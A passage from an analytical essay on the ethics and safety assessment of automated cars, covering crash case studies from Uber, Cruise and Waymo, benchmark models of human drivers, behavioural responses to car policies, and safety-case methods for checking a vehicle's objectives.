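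The risk of false alarms is a much weaker defence of what the software did after the pause. It had rechecked the hazard by then, yet it still braked gently because a collision was unavoidable. Uber's rule depended only on whether there would be a collision, whereas Goodall's formula takes severity into account and would favour a collision at 15 mph over one at 39 mph.

Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing factors. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The investigators concluded that she was looking at her phone, and that an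 attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but it suggests that an ordinary production car might not have killed her.

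After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of an impact. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). Engineers who have just studied a crash should be able to make their software handle that particular case, so this result is little evidence of how the software would respond to another unusual pedestrian.

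### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Before the first collision, the software correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. But it then misclassified the Cruise car's collision with her as a side impact, and moved the car to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged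 pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the same analysis: the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's position.

Pulling over is a sensible response to many side impacts, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again. The software therefore did roughly what its designers intended for the collision it had registered. Dennis and colleagues conceded this weakness when they claimed only that their agent acts correctly to the best of its beliefs.

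Better perception would have prevented the dragging, but a more cautious rule for handling uncertainty might have too. A stationary car blocks a lane and risks a second collision, but a car that moves with someone underneath will almost certainly injure them badly. After hitting something it can't identify, a car should therefore need strong evidence that nobody is trapped before it moves. The software had been tracking a nearby pedestrian moments earlier. When she disappeared from its picture of the scene just as the car hit something, it should have treated that as evidence that she might be underneath.

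Nobody seems to dispute that the car dragged her, but what Cruise told officials afterwards is contested. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the ground that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to review its conduct, found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Staff had played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention the dragging aloud, even though technical problems kept some officials from seeing it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

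The independence of the evidence is also limited. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the crash separately but had to rely mainly on the same commissioned reports. Cruise had released Exponent's report only in redacted form.

### Too polite to a school bus

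In the United States, drivers generally have to stop and wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm for children getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while its signals were still on. Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

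Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it on to clear the road. This older feature began to cause the behaviour only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

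This is an unusually clear example of an embedded value function with the wrong priorities. The cars could already put avoiding an obstruction ahead of staying stopped for children, but the two aims had not conflicted in this way until the predictions changed. Someone could have watched the earlier version wait correctly at hundreds of school buses without discovering the fault. Waymo's remedy was to change the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighed staying stopped for a school bus.

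Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September and installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. The fault therefore does not show up in crash rates, but it was still dangerous. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes one incident, documented by the Austin school district, in which a car briefly stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing.

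Whether the fix worked is disputed. Waymo said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November after the company said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 24 November, Topka emailed Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, writing that the district had documented 19 incidents in all (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). She asked whether the company would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

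An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with its stop arms out and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

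Six vehicles passed that bus, five of them driven by humans. That gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers, though one bus stop can't establish a rate. The comparison also leaves out that a bad priority in the software is present in every car that runs it, so a whole fleet can start ignoring stop arms at the same time, which human drivers don't do.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, though schools close for much of the summer and police don't cite every violation. NHTSA has not yet published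 its conclusions about what caused the later incidents.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8.30 in the morning. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. She got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was approaching in the opposite lane at 17 mph. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

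In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said this difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its technology, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

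The claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Crash records cannot confirm it, so it depends on the model and on which factors the model holds fixed.

### The driver who never looks away

The model is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") or a later version of it. Waymo developed it as a benchmark for testing its own software. As Victor (2021) describes it, the model represents an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the hazard. When a conflict develops, it simulates braking, braking while steering left and braking while steering right, and keeps whichever response turns out best.

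The response time comes from recordings of real drivers whose eyes were on the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that it depends on the "ramp-up time", roughly how long the situation takes to become plainly dangerous. People react faster when a danger develops abruptly. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how the simulated driver, after responding, brakes with steadily growing force up to a maximum.

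NIEON is a demanding benchmark in some respects, because no real person is always attentive or gets to choose the best of three outcomes. In simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, NIEON prevented 62 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent, according to The Robot Report. Waymo can also make the benchmark stricter by choosing a faster response time, which is much like choosing quicker drivers.

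A slower reaction could plausibly account for Waymo's 14 mph figure. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, a human who starts braking about a quarter of a second later than the software will hit the girl at 14 mph instead of 6. Waymo's statement gives only a single figure, but the result depends heavily on the chosen response time. If the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would fall below 12 mph.

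Peer review doesn't settle this either. In *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), Waymo describes the peer-reviewed papers as presenting methods for comparing its cars with human drivers. Approval of those methods doesn't extend to the calculation that the company published within a week of the crash.

### Would a careful driver have been slower?

NIEON compares only how the software and a human avoid a collision once a conflict has begun. In Waymo's tests, the imaginary human has the same speed and position as the automated car until then. So the attentive human in Santa Monica is presumably also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appears. If Waymo's car had passed the school at 30 mph, the imaginary human would have been driving at 30 too.

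By a rough calculation, the Waymo would have stopped before it reached her if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces that square by 253 (17² − 6²), and at 15 mph the square is only 225.

The table extends the calculation to the human driver. It assumes the girl appears at the same distance from the car in every row, both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the human takes 0.8 seconds to respond. The first row uses Waymo's own figures.

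| Speed before she appeared | Attentive human | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph | Hits her at just under 6 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits her at about 9 mph | Stops in time |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human driving at 12 mph would stop in time with any response time between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. An ordinary driver who slowed down for the school could therefore have done better than Waymo's car, even with slower reactions.

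There were good reasons to slow down. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. But the speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so many human drivers would probably have been going at least as fast as the Waymo. The model's attentive driver is a poor guide here because a driver can be attentive without being cautious. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists perceiving risk in time as a separate requirement for a model of a careful driver.

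The car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet before the point of impact. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give the car's speed inside the zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding there, but it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration before it had to brake.

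NHTSA is investigating whether the car kept to posted limits and whether it "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison leaves out both questions. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account may change.

### Sorting the failures

The failures fall into four kinds, and each calls for a different test.

| Failure | Example | A test that could reveal it |
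|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | Cruise's software registered a side impact | Compare the software's record with video of the scene |
| Missing outcome | Uber's rule ignored how severe an unavoidable crash would be | Ask it to choose between a fast and a slow collision |
| Wrong trade-off | Waymo's software put clearing the road above waiting for children | Create a conflict between the two aims |
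| Wrong comparison | Waymo's attentive human approached the school at the same speed | Vary the speed before the hazard appears |

One crash can involve several kinds of failure. In Tempe, the software misperceived the woman, delayed braking to reduce false alarms, and then did not account for the benefit of hitting her more slowly. Correcting any one of these might have saved her, so counting the crash as a perception failure and leaving the braking rules alone would be misleading. The omitted benefit of a slower impact resembles the missing terms that Knox and colleagues looked for in reward functions.

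Perception errors and design decisions can also be hard to tell apart. A changed prediction triggered the school bus violations, so they look like perception errors. But Waymo's recall remedy changed the cars' priorities, which was sound because a car should stay stopped for children even if it really is blocking the bus. In the January incident in Austin, a person made the perception error.

The Santa Monica crash is the least settled case. If investigators conclude that 17 mph was too fast beside a school at drop-off time, the planner gave too little weight to the children's safety relative to a shorter journey. If they find the speed reasonable, the car's design may not have been at fault, and Waymo's only mistake would be claiming more for the comparison than it could show.

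## How other people's responses change total harm

Even if every car in a fleet always picked the least harmful path, the fleet could still hurt more people than one with a different objective, because people may change what they do in response to how the cars behave. Over months or years, the cars' behaviour may affect how many people buy automated cars, whether motorcyclists wear helmets and when pedestrians step into the road. It makes sense to treat these as fixed when an investigator studies a single crash or a car's planner scores a single decision.

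### Acts and rules

Act consequentialists compare the results of the options in a single situation, while rule consequentialists compare the results of general rules, including how people behave once they know the rule. For example, a doctor might do some good by revealing one patient's secret. But if doctors did so whenever it seemed worthwhile, patients would stop confiding in them, and many would get worse treatment.

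The usual objection to judging rules is that it can require someone to follow a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship. The objection is weaker against software, because an exception an engineer writes goes into every car that runs the program. The exception is then part of the rule, and other people can learn it.

People can respond only to what they know or believe about automated cars. Anyone who crosses a road in San Francisco can see whether the cars give way, but hardly anyone will see one choose which of two motorcyclists to hit, and most companies don't publish their cars' objectives. Routine yielding is therefore much more likely to change people's behaviour than a rule for rare emergencies, unless that rule makes the news.

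### Cars that people want others to buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save pedestrians. The surveys ran between June and November 2015, and *Science* published the results the following year. Participants earned 25 cents each, and the researchers excluded those who failed an easy question about the scene, typically about a tenth of the sample.

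| Survey | People | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice for one pedestrian, and more did as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | Riding with a family member | Median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
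| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points between algorithms | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Requiring the sacrifice by law | Average agreement was below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car with or without such a law | Median likelihood was 21 with the law and 59 without it |

Participants were happy for other people to have the self-sacrificing car, and in the fourth survey they also gave it a median of 50 points on this question. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not doing what would be best for everyone.

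When each person chooses the car that is safest for them, everyone can end up at greater risk, as an example with invented figures shows. If every car minimised casualties, each person might face a yearly risk of death of 20 in a million. Someone who switched to a car that always protected its passengers would cut their own risk to 19 in a million and slightly raise everyone else's. If everybody switched, each person's risk would be 24 in a million, and anyone who switched back alone would face 25.

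A law could remove the temptation by requiring every car to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues feared that such a law would also deter buyers, and that slower adoption might cause more deaths than the law prevented. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving, and that each type of car causes deaths in proportion to its share of traffic.

| Automated cars | Fewer deaths per mile | Share of traffic | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars | Total |
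|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect passengers | 80% | 50% | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Minimise casualties | 82% | 30% | 700 | 54 | 754 |

The cars that minimise casualties are safer per mile, but 154 more people die each year under the law because humans do more of the driving. These cars would need to make up 48.8 per cent of traffic to keep annual deaths at 600, the total without the law. The law therefore increases deaths if it reduces autonomous cars' share of traffic from 50 per cent by more than 1.2 percentage points.

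Even that margin is probably too large, because the required rule matters only when a car has to choose between its passengers and other people, and those cases are likely to account for a small part of total harm. If the rule improved the 80 per cent reduction by 0.1 percentage points instead of two, a fall of about 0.06 percentage points in autonomous vehicles' share of traffic would cancel the gain.

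The loss of buyers might be temporary. If automated cars eventually took over all traffic, 180 people a year would die with the law and 200 without it. But at 20 lives saved a year, it would take nearly eight years to make up for one year of the extra deaths shown in the table.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 30 per cent figure can't be derived from the surveys, because a fall in the median likelihood of buying from 59 to 21 is not a sales forecast. Participants had just imagined their own deaths, and had no price, crash record or test drive to weigh against them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the answers reflected opinion when the issue was new to the public and might not last.

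Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, defend polling the public about such dilemmas, but they acknowledge that in many contexts people don't do what they say. They reply that the polls are meant to find out what people think a car should do, not how those people would drive. This is a fair defence of a survey about morality, but it doesn't support a prediction about sales, which depend on what people do. Carmakers don't advertise a choice between the two rules, so sales figures can't test the prediction yet.

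Robotaxis provide a little indirect evidence. Waymo has attracted enough passengers to expand quickly, though they can't look up how the planner weighs their safety against a pedestrian's. They evidently don't need a promise that the car will put them first, but they might still react badly to an announcement that it would sacrifice them.

Even discussing such cases might put people off autonomous vehicles. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) warned that confusing thought experiments with reality could slow the arrival of cars that are reliably safer than human drivers. Awad and colleagues tested whether exposing people to these dilemmas had an adverse effect and found no statistical evidence that it did. People disliked some of the solutions but did not react badly to the problem itself.

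The reactions of people other than buyers also affect adoption. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, says that perhaps the strongest argument against work on ethics is that it could delay automation and so lead to more deaths. He answers in part that cars have to behave acceptably to earn the public's trust. If a city's residents believed that automated cars favoured their passengers, the city might restrict the cars, which would also slow adoption.

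A manufacturer could try to please both groups by advertising fairness and building in self-protection. In his paper on crash decisions, Goodall warned that a company could hide such a preference in a neural network, where it could be detected only from long-term crash trends. Detecting it could take billions of miles of driving, by the estimate given earlier.

### The motorcyclist with a helmet

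Goodall uses the same example in both papers. A car that minimises the cost of damage has to hit one of two motorcyclists, and it hits the one wearing a helmet because he is less likely to suffer a serious brain injury. For the same reason, if it had to hit one of two cars, it would hit the one with the higher safety rating. Goodall objects that this is unfair because the car would target people who paid for protection and spare those who didn't.

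The rule could also discourage people from wearing helmets. Suppose a country has a million motorcyclists, nearly all of whom wear helmets, and 10,000 serious motorcycle crashes a year. A helmet cuts the risk of death in such a crash from 50 to 30 per cent. Automated cars face 20 forced choices a year between hitting a rider with a helmet and hitting one without. If the cars ignored helmets, they would hit ten of each, and eight riders would die. If they always hit the helmeted rider, six would die.

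Each of those decisions looks right on its own. But suppose one rider in a thousand responds by no longer wearing a helmet. About ten of the 10,000 serious crashes would then involve a rider who had stopped wearing one, causing two more deaths and cancelling the gain. If more riders gave up their helmets, the rule would increase deaths.

Self-interest alone wouldn't lead riders to take off their helmets. In this example, a helmet lowers a rider's yearly risk of death by 2 in 1,000. Taking it off would avoid the risk of being hit because of the helmet, which is only about 6 in a million. Some riders might react to a news story about cars aiming at helmeted riders without working out the odds, but that is speculation, and Goodall's argument doesn't depend on it. Nobody can observe the effect unless a fleet follows such a rule and riders find out.

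Still, the rule saves so few lives that even a small risk of discouraging helmets is a good reason to reject it. Engineers can avoid the problem by leaving helmets and safety ratings out of the harm model.

Some incentives of this kind might be useful. If a planner is programmed to hit the heavier of two cars because its occupants are better protected, heavy cars become slightly less attractive to own. Heavy cars endanger everyone else, so discouraging them could reduce harm. The value of the incentive depends on whether the feature that makes someone a target also protects or endangers other people. Discouraging helmets doesn't have the same benefit as discouraging heavy cars, because helmets don't endanger anyone.

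### Taking advantage of a car that yields

Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to study pedestrians and automated cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Crossing the road resembles a game of chicken. Each side does best if the other gives way, and the worst outcome occurs if neither does. Most human drivers will stop for someone in the road, but a few are drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a pedestrian usually has reason to wait.

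An automated car designed to avoid risk removes pedestrians' reason to yield. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross in front of such cars with impunity, and that the resulting delays could make automated cars less attractive in cities. He also thought the change might have a benefit, by encouraging neighbourhoods designed around walking.

His conclusion is mainly about delay, but the same reasoning can apply to injuries. Suppose pedestrians step out only if the chance that a car will fail to stop is below 1 in 100,000. Human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 1,000, so pedestrians wait. Automated cars fail 1 time in a million, so pedestrians step out. If pedestrians do this ten million times, cars will hit about ten of them. The automated cars therefore hit more people than human drivers did, even though they fail to stop a thousand times less often, because nobody stepped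 out in front of human drivers.

She might also mistake a human-driven car for an automated one. If she does so one time in 50, that mistake alone gives her a risk of 2 in 100,000 each time she steps out, twice the risk she was willing to accept. The automated fleet's crash record wouldn't include that harm, because a human driver would have hit her.

These predictions are about self-interested pedestrians who know the odds. Real people also act out of habit and politeness, and some are nervous around driverless vehicles. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 54 people had to cross a multi-lane road without traffic lights. Automated trucks made them perceive more risk and cross more cautiously, rather than exploit the trucks.

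The result may not apply to robotaxis. Trucks are frightening because of their size, whereas people who see small cars stop for them every day may become bolder. The researchers also identified another danger. A truck can hide vehicles in the far lane, so a truck that stops for a pedestrian could encourage them to walk into the path of another vehicle. Of the three interventions tested, a projected display for pedestrians worked best overall, improving both safety margins and awareness of the risk.

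Waymo reports a large reduction in pedestrian injury crashes on real roads, so any exploitation of its cars hasn't cancelled it out. But its record doesn't show how often people step out in front of the cars, or whether they do the same with human drivers.

Drivers can exploit a cautious car too. *The "good enough" ethical setting for self-driving cars* (Jenkins, 2016) imagines a driver on the wrong side of the road heading straight at an automated car. To minimise total harm, the car might have to endanger its own passengers to avoid a crash that the other driver is deliberately threatening. Jenkins suggested that cars might instead need "legality-adjusted aggregate harm minimisation", which would consider who was breaking the law.

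He acknowledged that society would have to decide how much each offence should count, since driving slightly over the speed limit is very different from playing chicken. The responsibility term in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is one attempt to express such an adjustment as a formula.

Judged by its results, yielding can be the better rule even when some drivers abuse it. Suppose drivers play chicken 1,000 times a year with cars that always move aside, and each encounter causes an average of 0.01 injuries, or ten in total. If the cars held their course to discourage this, each encounter might cause 0.5 injuries. Holding course would then reduce injuries only if it deterred more than 98 per cent of the encounters, and drunk drivers are hard to deter. Automated cars also carry cameras, so police could prosecute reckless drivers without anyone having to crash.

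Competition may nevertheless lead companies to make their cars yield less. A CityLab article (2018) describes two hypothetical firms, Wundacar and Farago, that sell cars or rides. Farago's cars slow down a little less near pedestrians, give way to cyclists a little less and try to edge through when people are crossing. They arrive a few seconds sooner, so passengers might begin to prefer them. This example isn't evidence that companies behave this way. But if Millard-Ball is right that pedestrians will hold up cautious cars, a company would gain even more by making its cars less cautious.

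### Moving deaths from one group to another

A bull bar is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle in a collision but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists. Over thousands of collisions, bull bars shift some of the harm from people inside vehicles to people outside them, even though a driver who fits one isn't choosing a victim. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares automated cars to bull bars to argue that the ethics of these cars is an engineering matter.

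A car's position in its lane can have a similar effect. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, Rahwan points out that lane position and aggressive overtaking can alter the risks to cyclists and passengers. Awad and colleagues illustrate the result with invented death counts, shown in the first three rows below. Program C extends their example.

| | Passengers | Cyclists | Total |
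|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Program C | 1 | 17 | 18 |

Under aggregate harm minimisation, A and B are equally good, and C is better than both. Replacing A with C would save 14 passengers and kill 12 more cyclists. C would still pass the European test that no group should be worse off than with conventional driving, because it would kill 17 cyclists rather than 20. A program that killed no passengers and 24 cyclists would fail the test, despite reducing total deaths from 100 to 24. Goodall, drawing on the philosopher Patrick Lin, similarly argued that society might reject an overall improvement if more cyclists died.

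In their European expert report, Bonnefon and colleagues set a further condition on redistributing risk. Cars may give cyclists more space, even if this leaves less for other road users, provided that the total harm to them doesn't rise above its current level. Both A and B in the table meet this condition, which leaves a wide choice about how to divide the improvement in safety.

Cyclists' responses can make these counts misleading. Suppose cars start passing closer, which raises the risk of death per hour of cycling by 25 per cent, and frightened cyclists ride 30 per cent less. Cyclist deaths would fall by an eighth (1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875), even though each hour of cycling would be more dangerous. If cars instead made cycling 20 per cent safer per hour and people cycled 50 per cent more, deaths would rise by a fifth. The European experts recommend comparing each group's harm with its exposure,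 such as the hours its members spend on the road, which avoids this problem.

Waymo's crash record shows no sign that its cars shift harm to people outside them, though a different lane position might have protected cyclists even better. Bull bars show that such a shift is possible, but the figures for lane position are hypothetical.

### More miles

Automated cars may also change how much people travel. A commuter who can sleep on the way may accept a longer journey, someone who can't drive may go out more often, and robotaxis add to traffic by driving empty between passengers. Private automated cars seem likely to increase total travel, but automated buses could reduce car use. The size of the overall effect is uncertain, partly because automated vehicles are still a small share of traffic in most places.

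How much the extra travel matters depends on how safe the cars are. If automated cars cause a fraction r less harm per mile than the driving they replace, their mileage has to grow by this fraction before total harm returns to its previous level:

growth = r / (1 − r)

Added travel is unlikely to cancel the benefit of a fleet with a record like Waymo's, which could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injuries rose. But it could easily cancel the benefit of a fleet that was only slightly safer than human drivers. If a fleet reduced injuries per mile by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent increase in travel would be enough.

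The formula assumes that the first automated miles replace human driving. If someone takes a robotaxi instead of a bus that would have run anyway, the trip adds car travel without replacing any human driving, and even a very safe robotaxi adds some risk. A planner can't correct for this because it selects a path only after the passenger has chosen how to travel.

Extra trips also have value. A blind person who can travel alone for the first time adds to total mileage, and perhaps very slightly to total injuries, but few people would call that a failure. In the European expert report, Bonnefon and colleagues say that benefits such as less congestion or pollution shouldn't compensate for an increase in physical harm. The blind person's trips may count against the cars if the benchmark is total harm, but not if it is harm per mile. The experts left manufacturers, policymakers and researchers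 to define the benchmark together.

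## Who checks the objective, and against what standard

Somebody must also decide whether a particular car meets the benchmark, often before the car has driven far enough for crash data to help. Safety engineers make such decisions with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. They break the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test result, an inspection or a formal proof to support it. They must also explain why the evidence is sufficient. If the main claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case.

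### From a principle to a test

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander adapt this method to ethics, starting from four principles in a British defence standard. In their version, developers must define the ethical requirements, preserve their intent when turning them into technical ones, show that the car satisfies them, and deal with any later behaviour that conflicts with them. A separate claim covers the engineers' conduct, which affects how far anyone can trust their test records.

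A "risk profile" links ethics to engineering by stating in writing which risks the developers will trade against each other. In an earlier draft, Menon and Alexander list ten profiles, two of them about fairness. "Fairness in improvement" means reducing everyone's risk by the same amount compared with human driving, and "fairness in outcome" means bringing everyone to a similar level of risk. Suppose human drivers impose a risk of 10 on cyclists and 4 on car occupants. Reducing both by 3 leaves cyclists at 7 and occupants at 1. Sharing the same total risk equally would put both groups at 4, leaving occupants no safer than with human drivers.

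Menon and Alexander left a full case study to later work. The table shows what one branch might look like, using the claim that cyclists bear no added risk. The details are invented, except for the 1.5 metres, which is the gap the UK's Highway Code advises for overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph.

| Step | Claim | Supporting evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Cyclists face no more risk per hour than from human drivers on the same streets | A benchmark that states which streets and injuries it covers | The benchmark includes dangerous roads the car never uses |
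| Trade-off | The car accepts delay to avoid adding to a cyclist's risk | Simulated scenes that vary only the delay | The car passes closer when waiting would take longer |
| Design | The planner rejects overtaking paths with a gap under 1.5 metres | Code inspection or a formal proof | Some combination of inputs lets a narrower path through |
| Behaviour | The car keeps this gap on real roads | Measurements from a sensor on the bicycle | The car logs 1.5 metres when the true gap is 1.1 |
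| Later behaviour | Software updates preserve the gap | The same tests, repeated for each release | A new release passes closer |

If the sensor records 300 passes without a violation, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the car breaks the rule on fewer than one pass in 100. That is weak evidence for a taxi that overtakes cyclists all day. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a violation. Most of those would have to be simulated, and the case would then also depend on simulated cyclists behaving like real ones.

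Cyclists could be worse off even if all five claims about the gap are well supported, because a car can also hit a cyclist when turning across her path, and a passenger can open a door into her. The case therefore needs a list of the ways the car could hurt a cyclist and an argument that the list is complete. Menon and Alexander think such a list is relatively likely to be incomplete while the technology is new.

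Crash data provide the final test, but they accumulate slowly. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had 65 crashes that injured cyclists in 271.3 million miles, or one every 4.2 million miles. A new software version with no such crashes would have to drive about 12.5 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher than the human one. With three, it would need about 32 million miles. The company might have replaced the version by then, so the evidence for its safety has to come mainly from the other tests.

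The method also doesn't determine which principles are acceptable. A company could write an excellent case proving that its cars favour their passengers. Menon and Alexander think such a company should tell both passengers and pedestrians, so that they can give informed consent to the risks they bear. Disclosure would help, but a cyclist who objects can withhold her consent only by staying off the road. Somebody outside the company has to set a minimum standard.

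### A better average

Positive risk balance is the obvious candidate for the standard. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), it usually means a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, though a credible target should also consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk. It is awkward as a legal test because the German ethics commission made it a condition for licensing, so an authority would have to rely on a prediction before the cars have much of a record.

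Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept a positive risk balance as necessary but argue that it isn't sufficient. They imagine one fleet that halves total deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses, and another that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent but causes all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. Both fleets have a positive risk balance, even though the first moves risk onto a vulnerable group and the second drives negligently.

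The point about negligence is partly legal. Courts judge what a driver did on a particular occasion, so a good record is no defence to running a red light. Widen, a law professor, and Koopman write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold software to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. A car that runs red lights has a defect its maker can correct, and a good average safety record is a poor reason not to correct it, even if some purposes of punishing drivers, such as expressing blame, don't apply to software.

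Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which another safety feature hides the harm done by the driving software. Suppose older cars have 100 fatal crashes over a given distance. New cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 when people drive them and 90 when the software does. The manufacturer can truthfully claim a 10 per cent improvement, although using the software raised fatal crashes by an eighth. A regulator who compares the new car only with the average car on the road would miss that increase. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of a driver-supervised feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off.

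Their remedy is to require a fleet to have both fewer at-fault crashes and fewer crashes in total than human drivers. The total matters because a car can help cause a crash without being legally at fault, as when it brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. They also suggest that in an unavoidable crash, a car may try to reduce the harm but may not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger. This rule would protect the woman in the café, but they concede that it probably isn't optimal on at least some utilitarian views.

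The main reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 for introducing automated cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers. Menon and Alexander report estimates from such studies that this would prevent 500,000 deaths over fifty years compared with a more cautious policy. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected over 271.3 million miles, so replacing a million of those miles with human driving would mean about three more injury crashes.

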